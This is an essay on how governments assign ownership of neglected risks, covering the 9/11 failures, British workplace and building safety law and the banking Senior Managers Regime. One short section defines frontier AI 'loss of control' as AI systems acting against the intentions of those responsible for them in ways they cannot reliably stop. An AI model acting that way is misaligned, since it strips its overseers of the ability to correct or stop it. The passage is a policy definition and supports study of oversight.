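# Institutional designs that force explicit ownership of unclaimed risks

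## How a risk goes unclaimed, and what owning one requires

Modern states divide the work of keeping people safe among many bodies. One agency inspects food, another certifies aircraft, a central bank supervises lenders, and companies answer for much of what they sell. Each public body has a mandate, which is the set of tasks and powers that a law or government decision gives it. Most hazards fall within at least one mandate, but some fall within none, or are divided among several so poorly that people can know about the danger for years while nobody has the job of dealing with it. Institutional designs that force explicit ownership are the laws, offices and procedures governments use to try to close these gaps, chiefly by deciding who must manage a risk before it causes a disaster.

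An unclaimed risk is a known risk that no body or person has a clear duty to manage. It differs from a hazard that nobody has noticed yet, which calls for research, and from a contested risk, which several bodies want to manage. Meat grown from cell cultures was a contested case. Johnson (2019), in *Conflict Over Cell-Based Meat*, traced a 2018 dispute between the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture. Both had statutory authority over the product, and the federal scheme for dividing biotechnology among agencies gave them too little guidance. Such a dispute is costly for firms, but it draws attention and somebody will eventually rule on it, whereas an unclaimed risk prompts no dispute.

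Having many possible regulators can produce neglect as well as conflict. William Buzbee, a law professor, calls this the "regulatory commons" problem, after the story of herders who ruin a shared pasture because each bears only part of the damage. He argues that when many legislators or agencies could address a social ill, each has a predictable incentive to leave it alone, even if the ill is widely recognised. The number of bodies with some authority over a risk therefore matters much less than whether any of them must use it.

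### How the gap opens

Some risks go unclaimed because they emerge after agencies' mandates are written. Lawmakers define an agency's powers around the hazards they can see, so when a new technology arrives, someone has to decide whether those powers cover it. Maor (2010), in *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims*, studied four cases in which the FDA faced that choice: gene therapy, complex diagnostic tests developed in laboratories, human tissue transplants and human cloning. He argued that a regulator is most likely to announce its authority over a novel technology when its reputation is at stake. That happens when new information shows the likely harm to be serious, or when a rival agency moves to formalise its own authority, or fails to do so although it officially should. Four cases at one agency are thin support for a general rule, but if the rule holds, a new risk can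 go unclaimed until it threatens a regulator's reputation.

A harm can also cross several mandates. The 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan panel that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the US Congress, found that intelligence agencies working abroad were watching for attacks on American interests there, while domestic agencies were waiting for evidence of sleeper cells, meaning terrorists already settled inside the country. The attackers were foreigners who had entered the United States to strike there, and "no one was looking for a foreign threat to domestic targets". The danger was known, and the president's daily intelligence briefing on 6 August 2001 included an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US".

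Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, told the Commission that he and his superior, Condoleezza Rice, did not feel they had the job of coordinating domestic agencies. They thought it belonged to a White House counterterrorism group. A member of that group's staff said the group had not told the agencies how to respond. The same thing happened at a lower level. In March 2000 the CIA's Bin Ladin unit received a cable reporting that a man the agency had lost track of that January had flown to Los Angeles. Several people opened it, but nobody acted. The officer who had once followed the case was no longer responsible for it.

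Domestic regulation has produced similar gaps even without secrecy. Construction Briefing, a trade publication, reported the findings of the public inquiry into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people. A range of departments and other bodies were responsible for building regulations, product regulations, product testing and building control in England and Wales, an arrangement the inquiry called "too complex and fragmented". Although each task had a body in charge of it, central government and the industry's other responsible bodies failed for decades to look properly at the danger of combustible materials in the outer walls of tall blocks of flats.

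The moral side of this difficulty is usually called the problem of many hands, a name given to it by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. He thought that blaming the person at the top, or blaming everybody together, distorts responsibility. He proposed asking whether each person's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

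In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejected the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will" because, if it clears one official, it clears all the others too, and then nobody is responsible. But he conceded that even after investigators have given every individual a fair share of blame, the shares may add up to far less than the harm. The people who knew about a defect may also have lacked the power to fix it, while those who could have fixed it did not know.

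Thompson proposed that a government or organisation designate particular people as overseers in advance, rather than look for a culprit after a disaster. Overseers would monitor its structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect the task, everyone knows whom to blame, even if many hands caused the disaster. Overseers need independence and knowledge, and he admits that the two conflict, since the best inside information comes from friendships with insiders. He also notes the irony that his solution to the problem of many hands creates more of them, with more precisely defined responsibilities.

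### Why officials decline

Old mandates and crossed mandates explain how a gap opens, but not why a sensible official who notices one would leave it open. Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, argues that officials arrange their work to avoid blame. He and Henry Rothstein set out part of this argument in *Business Risk Management in Government*, a 2000 paper for Britain's public spending auditor. When each public body concentrates on limiting its own exposure, they wrote, bodies push risks onto one another, and the greatest exposure can end up with the politically weakest organisation instead of the one best placed to cope. In their example, a transport operator closes a subway station during a street festival to prevent crowding. This limits the operator's own risk, but the crowd builds up in the street above, where it is a problem for the police or the bus company.

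Hood's book *The Blame Game* (2010) extended the account. As Boerbaitz summarised it in a review, officials can avoid blame by managing appearances, such as by spinning the story or keeping a low profile. They can also choose strict procedures that are easy to defend, or use what Hood calls an agency strategy, allocating formal responsibility and jurisdiction so that blame lands elsewhere. The agency strategy is the one that leaves risks unclaimed. An official who accepts a risk gets no thanks for preventing a disaster and faces questions if one happens, while an official who has said the matter lies outside the department's remit has an answer ready.

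How far blame drives behaviour is uncertain, partly because motives are hard to observe. Boerbaitz points out that a minister who delegates a decision may want expertise closer to the work or may want protection from blame, and the organisation chart looks the same in both cases. Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, examined six British systems of risk regulation. Only half came under substantial pressure for more openness, their responses varied, and the pattern only partly fitted blame prevention. There is also evidence against the assumption that avoiding blame helps politicians. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, found in survey experiments that elected executives who claimed blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because they looked like better leaders.

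These findings conflict less than they seem to. Miller and Reeves tested elected leaders during a crisis, when the public is watching and silence looks weak. Maor's regulators also stepped forward when their inaction was about to become embarrassing. Nobody is watching an official who quietly declines a risk years in advance. Fear of blame therefore probably drives officials away from a risk when nobody would notice them declining it and towards it when people would. If so, designers could make use of that fear.

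### Four parts of ownership

Naming an owner for a risk is only the first step. A person or body fully owns a risk when they have a duty to watch it, a duty to act on it, and the means to act, and must answer for failure. Any one of these four conditions can be missing while the other three are met, as the example of a smoke alarm on the stairs of a small block of flats illustrates.

Suppose the residents employ a caretaker. In one block, he must replace dead batteries, has a ladder and spare batteries, and will be dismissed after a failure, but nobody has told him to test the alarm. He has no duty to watch for the problem, so the battery dies without his knowing. In a second block, he must test the alarm each week and account for his log at the residents' meeting, and he has the batteries, but his job stops at writing down the result. When the log shows a dead alarm, he has no duty to fix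 it. In a third, he must both test and repair the alarm and will lose his job over a fire, but the landlord keeps the ladder locked away, so he has the duties and the blame without the means. In a fourth, he has the duties and the ladder, but nobody ever checks whether he has done the work. He may be conscientious, but if he isn't, the residents will find out only when there is a fire.

The same test applies to the events of 2001. No agency was watching for foreign attackers inside the country, and the domestic agencies had no plan and no instructions to act. Some means did exist. The Federal Aviation Administration could order new security measures, but none of its few directives that summer tightened checkpoints or security on board. When it came to who should answer for the failure, the Commission chose not to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad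 actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson found the decision understandable but thought future decision makers would learn less from an account that leaves individuals out.

### A small invented example

In this invented example of shared blame, a safeguard would prevent a disaster and would cost the body that installs it 4 units of money and effort. Without the safeguard, the expected blame for the disaster (its probability multiplied by the penalty) is 10 units. The example assumes that bodies care only about their own costs and blame, so the harm to the public, which may be a thousand units, does not affect their decisions.

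If a safeguard costs 4 and prevents an expected loss of 10, a body that carries all the blame will install it. If five bodies share the blame equally, each expects to lose only 2, so none will spend 4 alone, although together they would save 10. With two bodies, each expects to lose 5 and would install the safeguard if sure that the other would not, though each would rather wait for the other to do it. With three, each expects to lose about 3.3, which is less than the safeguard costs, so each does better by waiting whatever the others do.

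The five bodies could split the bill at 0.8 each, well below the 2 that each stands to lose. But a body that stays out of the deal still gets the protection without paying, and no one is responsible for bringing the five together to arrange it.

Suppose the government now names one of the five as owner, so that it carries the full 10 in blame, but leaves the power to install the safeguard with another. The owner would spend 4 on the safeguard but has no power to install it, so it expects 10 whatever it does. The body with that power used to expect 2 in blame and now expects none, which makes it even less likely to spend 4. The safeguard still goes uninstalled, even though the risk now has a named owner.

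Giving the owner the power to act is not enough either. Suppose the owner can install the safeguard, but can also spend 1 unit on a written risk assessment that would cut its blame after a disaster from 10 to 2. Its total loss is 1 + 2 = 3 with the paperwork and 4 with the safeguard, so it chooses the paperwork. Hood and Rothstein warned that risk management could be a fig leaf, with a trail of documents used to defend having done nothing of substance. An owner has to answer for the state of the risk, and documenting the risk must not be enough to meet that duty.

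### The risks of frontier AI

Artificial intelligence is a current test of these ideas. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. Misuse means people using such a system to cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Loss of control means AI systems acting against the intentions of those responsible for them, in ways that those people cannot reliably stop. It can happen even if no one intends harm.

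The International AI Safety Report covers both misuse and loss of control. IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, lists malicious use among the report's three categories of risk and puts possible loss of control under malfunctions. More than 100 independent experts, nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the second edition. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026), that edition treats some risks from the most capable systems as already causing real harm and others as uncertain but potentially severe. Misuse can fall under several agencies' mandates, since a model that helps a poisoner concerns public health, the police and whoever regulates software companies. Loss of control is closer to a risk that emerged after the relevant laws were written.

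Governments and courts have tried several ways to assign risks like these, mostly in older fields:

- **Named duty holders:** safety law places a duty on the person or organisation that creates or controls the risk.
- **Named managers:** a bank must identify the individual who answers for each important part of its business.
- **A responsible committee:** one body must watch for dangers to the whole financial system and act on them.
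- **Lead departments and risk registers:** a government lists its main risks and designates a department to plan for each.
- **Duties to assess:** a law obliges a government to study and report on certain risks at fixed intervals.
- **Liability for regulatory inaction:** a court awards damages against a public body that failed to use its powers, or orders it to decide.

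## Named duty holders in British safety law

One way to ensure that a risk has an owner is to make whoever creates it responsible for it. Britain based its workplace safety law on that idea in 1974, on the advice of a committee under Lord Robens, a former Labour politician who had run the state-owned National Coal Board. The committee found that Britain had plenty of safety rules and inspectors, but also hazards that nobody was required to manage.

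### Too much law, too few owners

In *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), Robens and his colleagues counted nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of supporting regulations. Five government departments and seven inspectorates enforced them in England, with help from local authorities. A single chemical works might answer to several inspectorates. Yet about five million people worked in places that no safety statute covered, including schools, hospitals and airports.

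The committee's best example was Dudgeons Wharf in London, where contractors were demolishing tanks that had held myrcene oil. Fire officers visited, decided that the site might legally be a factory, and concluded that the Factory Inspectorate was responsible for it. The factory inspector was unsure whether factory law or the construction regulations applied, and asked his superior. The question was still unresolved two weeks later, when there was an explosion at the site. Robens did not think the legal confusion had caused the explosion, but he objected that officials had to work out which law applied before they could ask who knew most about oil tanks.

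The committee thought that more rules would not have closed such gaps. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months and recorded 270 reportable accidents, only 50 of which involved a clear breach of a regulation. Most of the others came from habits of work, untidy sites and human error. The committee also suspected that the amount of law did harm by teaching managers and workers to treat safety as the inspector's job. It wanted the main responsibility to lie with "those who create the risks and those who work with them".

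However, accidents at power presses fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971 after Britain introduced regulations on them in 1965, and Robens accepted this as strong evidence that a precise rule can work. The committee therefore kept a place for detailed regulations where officials could describe both the problem and the remedy exactly and expected neither to change. A general duty would cover everything else.

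The committee wanted each company to put a director in charge of safety, as it would for production or marketing. But it decided against requiring all larger firms to appoint a safety officer, because a mandatory appointment can lead everyone else to act as though they were less responsible for safety themselves. Parliament did not require companies to have a safety director either, though banking law later adopted the idea of a named senior individual.

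Robens was an awkward champion of responsibility. Ashton (2022) recounts in *Reflections on Robens* that he was chairman of the Coal Board in 1966 when one of its waste tips slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan, killing 144 people, most of them children. He wrongly blamed the disaster on springs that nobody had known about. Iain McLean, an academic who studied the official papers decades later, called Robens's appointment to lead a safety inquiry "beyond satire".

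### Duties without a list of hazards

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 places its central duties on employers. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure its employees' health, safety and welfare at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Its specific requirements include safe equipment, training and a written safety policy. Section 3 requires every employer to run its business without exposing other people to health or safety risks, so far as is reasonably practicable.

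Neither section lists hazards, so an employer who brings in a new machine or chemical owes the duty from the first day, whether or not any official has heard of it. The historian Mike Esbester writes that general duties were meant to let regulation respond to individual situations and changing technologies.

Section 3 addressed a gap in the older statutes, which mostly protected employees, and only in the kinds of workplace they named. Robens described a laundry owner who had a spin-dryer that a factory inspector had found defective. The owner moved it to a self-service launderette he also ran. Since no staff worked there, neither of the two likely statutes applied, and the machine later caused very serious injuries to two children. In 1964 the jib of a crane fell on a passing coach in north London and killed seven passengers. The official investigation recommended bringing the public within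 the Factories Act, but nothing came of it. Under section 3, employers owe a duty to people like these children and passengers, without an inspector or minister first having to decide that launderettes or cranes need a rule.

Section 40 of the Act requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In February 1975 an MP asked for the burden of proof to move to the prosecution, but the minister, Harold Walker, refused. He replied that defendants would already have considered what they could do as part of their statutory duty (Hansard, 1975).

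In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords upheld the convictions of two companies and a director after a man died driving a dumper truck on a building site. Investigators never established exactly how it happened, according to Casemine's *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*. According to Inner Temple Library's *R v Chargot (trading as Contract Services) and others* (2008), the prosecution had to prove only a risk of injury arising from a state of affairs at work, and did not need to identify specific breaches. The employer then had to prove its defence. This goes a long way towards solving the problem of many hands, at least for companies, because prosecutors do not have to find out which person made the mistake.

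Section 40 is hard on defendants because a jury may convict while it still has a reasonable doubt about whether the employer could have done more, as the judges who first upheld it admitted. In *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021), a nursing home company and one of its directors tried to reopen the point after a resident died of scalds from a bath. The Court of Appeal refused, repeating the earlier reasoning that people who run a business have chosen a regulated activity and know the facts about their own precautions. In the most complicated cases, the defendant may also be the only one with the relevant expertise, and prosecutors might be unable to prove what it should have done. This last reason carries the most weight where a technology is new and its maker understands it better than any official.

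Under section 37, a director or manager is also guilty of a company's offence if it involved their consent, connivance or neglect. Since 2008, the maximum sentence has been two years in prison.

### What "reasonably practicable" asks

The phrase "reasonably practicable" was in use well before 1974. Its classic interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a civil claim by a miner's widow. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, Mr Edwards died when a stretch of underground roadway collapsed on him, and the Board argued that shoring it up would have cost too much. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains that an owner could escape liability only by proving that this had not been reasonably practicable.

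The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may omit a precaution only if this sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The owner must do this calculation before the accident, and a version reconstructed by lawyers afterwards is not enough. The Board had not proved its case, so the widow won.

Unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the test can require a measure that costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a barrier costs £150,000 and would prevent harm worth £100,000, counting the chance of an accident and the value placed on the injuries. Under *Edwards* the employer should install it, since few judges would call a cost half as large again as the benefit grossly disproportionate. If the barrier cost £5 million, the employer could refuse. The courts have never fixed the ratio at which a cost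 becomes grossly disproportionate. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator set up under the Act, likewise says in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that a duty holder must adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

The employer's calculation also differs from the one in the invented example of shared blame, where each body compared the cost of a safeguard only with its own share of the blame. Under *Edwards*, the owner must weigh that cost against the whole risk to the people exposed.

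### Piper Alpha and permission to operate

The general duties in the 1974 Act already applied to the North Sea on 6 July 1988, when gas exploded on the Piper Alpha platform and 167 people died in the deadliest accident in the history of offshore oil. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. He concluded that a maintenance crew had probably removed a safety valve from a pump and put a metal plate in its place without sealing it tightly. The night shift did not know this and started the pump when the other pump failed. The platform had a system of written permits meant to prevent such a mistake, but staff did not follow it properly, and managers at the operator, Occidental, had been too easily satisfied that it worked. Two other platforms kept producing into shared pipelines while Piper Alpha burned.

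Cullen also faulted the Department of Energy, whose inspectors had visited and missed the failings. The department was responsible for getting oil out of the North Sea as well as for safety on the platforms. On his recommendation the government moved offshore safety to HSE in 1991 and then made the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992.

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that an operation is safe enough to run. Under the 1992 regulations, the operator of each platform had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, show that it had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable, and explain how it would manage and audit safety. HSE had to accept the case before the platform could operate. Platforms already running had until late 1995 to get their cases accepted. Regulations made in 2015 now govern the system, and the burden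 of proof in section 40 also applies to those regulations.

Under a general duty, a company can start work without anybody asking who owns a particular risk, and the question often comes up only after someone has been hurt. The offshore rules settle ownership first, because a platform may not run without a named operator and an accepted safety case. If nobody claims the risk, the activity that creates it cannot go ahead, so the company that wants the revenue has a strong reason to come forward as the owner.

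### Grenfell Tower and the accountable person

No such rule applied to tall blocks of flats in June 2017, when fire climbed the outside of Grenfell Tower. In its final report of September 2024, the public inquiry under Sir Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge, found that responsibility had been fragmented in the tower's refurbishment as well as in building control. The firms that chose the materials for the outer wall each thought somebody else was responsible for checking that the materials were safe. Manufacturers had marketed the panels and insulation dishonestly. Officials in the housing ministry were well aware of the dangers of such panels by 2016 but failed to act.

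At the time of the inquiry's report, the housing ministry was responsible for building regulations, the business department for construction products, and the Home Office for the fire services. The inquiry proposed a single construction regulator answering to a single secretary of state. Its tasks would include regulating products, overseeing building control and licensing contractors who work on high-rise buildings. In February 2025 the government accepted the proposal for a single regulator but would not let it test and certify products, because it would then be policing its own certificates.

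The Building Safety Act 2022, which followed a review by former HSE chair Judith Hackitt, makes specific people or companies responsible for safety risks in individual buildings. In England, its strictest rules cover blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys high that contain two or more homes. The accountable person, usually a company, is whoever owns the common parts of the building or has to repair them. If there are several, the one responsible for the structure and exterior is the principal accountable person and must register the building. Allowing people to live in an unregistered block is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Accountable persons must also assess the risks of fire spreading and of structural collapse, take all reasonable steps to prevent them, and prepare a safety case report for the regulator.

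The Act applies the same rule to construction. Developers need the regulator's approval before they start building and its completion certificate before anyone moves in.

The Building Safety Regulator has 12 weeks to decide on plans for a new high-rise block, but in 2025 many decisions were taking more than twice as long. Developers blamed slow procedures and a shortage of qualified staff, while the regulator replied that many applications did not show how the building would comply. Owners need the same approval for major work on existing towers, so the delays also held up the removal of dangerous cladding and prolonged the risk to people living there. The government brought in new leadership and a dedicated unit for new buildings in 2025. In January 2026 it moved the regulator out of HSE into a body of its own, as a first step towards the single construction regulator.

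The rule against starting without an owner may still be sound, but the delays show that it depends on how many cases the regulator must judge and how prepared the firms are. Offshore, HSE had to judge the safety cases of a few hundred installations run by large companies, and it gave the existing ones years to comply. The building regulator took on thousands of towers, as well as new projects by firms that had never had to argue that a whole building was safe.

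### How much credit the law deserves

Elliott and Appleby point out in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that more than 650 people a year were dying at work when the 1974 Act became law. In the year to March 2025 the figure was 124. They credit the Act with much of the improvement but accept that social and economic trends may have contributed.

Those trends could account for much of the fall. If half of a country's workers were in heavy industry, where 6 in every 100,000 die each year, and half were in offices, where 1 does, the average would be 3.5. If heavy industry then shrank to a tenth of the workforce, the average would fall to 1.5, a drop of 57%, even if no workplace became safer. Britain closed most of its mines and many of its factories after 1974, and HSE has long warned that part of the fall reflects the move to lower-risk service work.

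The earlier record is a second reason for caution. According to the figures Robens used, the death rate in factories fell from an average of 17.5 per 100,000 workers a year in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s, a drop of about three quarters under the detailed rules that the committee wanted to cut back. Robens worried because the rate showed no clear trend during the 1960s. The long decline after 1974 is consistent with the new law restarting progress, but also with heavy industry closing down.

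Construction offers a better comparison, because Britain still has a large building industry. Construction accidents killed well over a hundred workers a year in the 1970s and 35 in the year to March 2025. A changing mix of jobs alone can't easily explain that fall, though better equipment and medical care must also have helped. Overall, the evidence supports the view that the law contributed, but it does not show whether general duties did more than the specific regulations, inspectors and codes of practice that came with them.

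No fire or explosion on a British offshore installation since Piper Alpha in 1988 has killed nearly as many people. But the North Sea had also produced oil and gas for about two decades before 1988 without a disaster of that size, so the record since then is encouraging but weak evidence that the safety regime works. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected a large sample of installations, all with accepted safety cases, and found poor maintenance on many of them, including of equipment meant to contain a major accident.

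### Paper owners and vague duties

The strongest objection to safety cases is that a company can own a risk on paper without managing it in practice. The plainest example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 men on board. The Ministry of Defence had recently paid contractors for a safety case for the aircraft, and took it as assurance that the aircraft was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, found in 2009 that the contractors had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, missed the danger that destroyed it, and left more than two fifths of the listed hazards unresolved.

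The 1974 Act gives some protection against employers treating paperwork as a substitute for safety. The offence in sections 2 and 3 is failing to ensure safety, so a safety file helps an employer only if it shows that nothing more was reasonably practicable. A good file may even count against a company that ignored its findings. That protection depends on someone checking that the file matches what happens on site. Piper Alpha had a permit system, and a visitor who read the procedure without following a permit through a shift change would have seen nothing wrong.

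The second objection is that nobody knows what a general duty requires until a court decides. Trade unions raised it at the outset. The Trades Union Congress, in evidence that Ashton quotes, opposed replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care and warned that safety would suffer if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties. Neil Kinnock, then a Labour backbencher, mocked the Robens philosophy as the belief that less law would mean more safety.

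Two workers for a company called HTM were moving a mobile lighting tower during the building of a road when it touched power cables and electrocuted them. The tower extended to 9.1 metres, and the cables were at 7.5 metres. HTM wanted to argue that it could not have foreseen what the men did, and in 2006 the Court of Appeal allowed it to put that argument to a jury. The trade-union research institute ETUI-REHS, which describes the accident in *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive*, saw the ruling as a sign that the British "reasonably practicable" qualification let employers escape a duty that European law made unconditional. The European Commission took the same view and lost in the European Court of Justice in 2007.

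Robens answered the charge of vagueness by arguing that managers and workers would learn something new from a plain statement by Parliament. Lawyers might know what the courts expect of a careful employer, but managers and workers do not. Codes of practice would supply the detail, and officials and industry could revise them faster than statutes. Some factory regulations had taken five years to go from first draft to law, and one set had taken fifteen. This argument is persuasive for machinery and building sites, where experience has produced good codes. It is weaker in a field such as frontier AI, where there is little settled practice to write down and the first court judgment may come only after the first disaster.

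### Where the four parts hold

The main strength of British safety law is that duty holders have the power to act on the risk, because the law places the duty on the party that already controls the factory, platform or building. The Building Safety Act may still leave a gap, since an accountable person may be a company that owns one block of flats and little else, and so lacks the money to replace a wall.

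British safety law also imposes duties to watch and to act. Nobody can do the *Edwards* computation without looking for the risk, and a safety case requires the operator to record what it found and what it has done. Offshore and in tall buildings, an official provides extra assurance by reading the result before anyone is exposed.

Having to answer for failure is the least reliable part of the system, because it depends on someone choosing to prosecute. HSE's *Priorities for enforcement of Section 3 of the HSWA 1974* (2003) gives lower priority to several dangers to the public for which other regulators have responsibilities, including doctors' clinical judgements, road traffic and deaths in custody. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it means that a risk can have a duty holder in law while each regulator leaves enforcement to another, which is how risks went unclaimed in the first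 place. *The Escalating Crisis of Health and Safety Law Enforcement in Great Britain* (2022) is more critical, arguing that self-regulation leaves employees carrying the risks of their jobs. Occidental never faced criminal charges over Piper Alpha, and more than nine years after the Grenfell fire nobody had stood trial for the deaths.

Even with better enforcement, a duty on whoever creates or controls a risk would not cover a ministry's failure to regulate it. The ministry whose officials knew about the cladding by 2016 neither made the panels nor owned the tower.

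## Named managers in British banks

British banking law assigns risks to people, whereas safety law puts its main duties on organisations, which can pay a fine without any individual having to explain the failure. Since March 2016, every bank has had to tell its regulators which senior individual answers for each part of its business. The idea came out of the 2008 financial crisis, when taxpayers put up as much as £133 billion in cash to rescue banks and regulators penalised hardly any of the people who had run them.

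### Two excuses

Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in July 2012, after the scandal over banks rigging Libor, an interest rate used to price loans around the world. *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Commission's report, described two excuses that had protected senior bankers. The main one was ignorance. Executives knew that nobody would punish them for what they could not see and "promptly donned the blindfolds". When they plainly had known, they said that everyone had been party to the decision, so no individual was to blame. The Commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects commit the murder together.

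The Approved Persons Regime already vetted people before they took important jobs in British finance. The Commission thought it gave a "largely illusory impression of regulatory control", because nobody had specific responsibilities that a regulator could judge them against. In 2012 a tribunal cancelled a £100,000 fine on John Pottage, who had run the British wealth management business of the Swiss bank UBS. The business had serious failings in its controls, but the regulator had not proved that Pottage's own response to them was unreasonable.

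The Commission wanted banks to assign every key responsibility to a specific senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or taking the decision in a committee. Otherwise, it warned, "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The government accepted its principal recommendations within three weeks, as Jennings-Mares (2013) reported in *Changing Banking for Good or for Better?*

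### How a bank assigns its risks

Two regulators run the resulting system. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets. The rules for the most senior people are called the Senior Managers Regime.

Before appointing a senior manager, a bank must satisfy itself that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, then apply to the regulators for approval. The roles include chief executive, head of finance, head of operations, and the outside directors who chair the board and its main committees. According to its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the PRA received 1,360 applications in the year to September 2020 and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. It interviewed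 about 5% of candidates and had never formally refused one. Because firms can withdraw candidates before a decision, outsiders cannot tell from the lack of refusals how strict the check is.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person answers for. Some duties come with the job. The head of finance, for example, always answers for managing the bank's financial resources. The regulators also publish a list of responsibilities that each bank must assign to its senior managers, such as the handling of whistleblowers and outsourced work. If two people share a responsibility, the regulators treat each as answerable for all of it.

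The bank then combines the statements into a responsibilities map, which sets out its management structure and who is responsible for what. The map must have no gaps, because the FCA's rules require a bank to have, at all times, a senior manager with overall responsibility for each of its activities, business areas and management functions. If someone runs an area that no standard role covers, the bank must put that person forward for a catch-all role, the "other overall responsibility" function.

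Like the general duties in safety law, this rule covers hazards that officials did not foresee when they wrote it. A bank that starts a new line of business must assign it an owner at once. Regulators have also used the same system for risks that cut across a bank. The PRA has set out what it expects of senior managers on algorithmic trading and crypto-assets. In 2019 it told banks and insurers to make a senior manager responsible for the financial risks of climate change, which had seldom been one executive's job before.

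Finally, senior managers have to act on the risks they own. Conduct rules require them to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively and to oversee any work they delegate. Since May 2016 they have also had a statutory duty of responsibility. A regulator can penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a regulatory requirement, the manager was responsible for the activity involved, and the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. This test covers what a manager ought to have found out, so not knowing about a problem is no longer a safe defence. *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2016) set out the FCA's first proposals for enforcing the duty.

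A larger group of staff below the senior managers could do serious harm through their mistakes. Their employers, rather than the regulators, must certify each year that they are fit for their jobs. The old system required regulators to approve nearly 14,800 people at the firms the PRA supervises. By 2020 there were about 7,850 senior manager roles, so officials could spend more time on each.

### The burden of proof that Parliament dropped

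The Commission had wanted a tougher duty, under which the responsible managers would have had to show that they had taken all reasonable steps once a regulator had won its case against their bank. Parliament enacted a version of this in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. The regulator would have had to prove only that the bank had broken a requirement and that the manager was responsible for that activity. The manager would then have been guilty of misconduct unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps.

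One argument for reversing the burden of proof is that managers know what they did and why, while a regulator has to reconstruct it years later from emails and minutes. Pottage's case showed how hard that can be. Lawyers argued that the reversal was unfair. The law firm CMS, in its commentary *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013), objected that boards take key decisions collectively, and that reversing the burden "smacks of changing the rules to win the game". CMS also thought the existing approval system had worked reasonably well for over ten years, which was hard to argue so soon after the crisis. Other lawyers doubted that the reversal was compatible with the presumption of innocence in European human rights law, because the penalties could be so severe.

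In these cases a regulator needs to show only that its claim is more likely than not to be true, so the burden of proof decides a case only when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. That may happen quite often, because committee minutes rarely record who asked what. Sparse records count against the regulator under the present duty, whereas a reversed burden would have made them count against the manager. But managers who expect to have to prove their innocence also have a strong motive to produce paperwork for its own sake, like the owner in the invented example of shared blame who preferred a written assessment to a safeguard.

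In October 2015, five months before the regime was due to start, the Treasury announced it would drop the reversed burden of proof. It had decided to extend the regime from banks to almost all financial firms, many of them tiny, and said the reversed burden would be disproportionate for them. This only partly explains the decision, since ministers could have kept the reversal for banks alone. Banks had lobbied against it, and the government was by then seeking better relations with the City. Labour opposed the change. Tracey McDermott, the FCA's acting head, said the reversal had never been a panacea and that the industry's preoccupation with it risked distracting managers from the rest of the reforms. The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 replaced it with the present duty, under which the regulator must prove that the manager's steps fell short.

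The result for bank managers is closer to safety law than it first appears, because the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 shifts the burden of proof to employers but not to their directors.

### Enforcement since 2016

The FCA opened 34 investigations under the regime between March 2016 and September 2020, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. The consultancy Bovill obtained these figures through a freedom of information request, and MoneyAge reported them in *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. Bovill's comparison of the 34 investigations with the nearly 50,000 firms under the regime is unfair because about 48,000 of them had joined only in December 2019. The PRA reported in its evaluation that it had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016 and that 16 were still open. Most of its completed cases concerned conduct from before the regime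 began.

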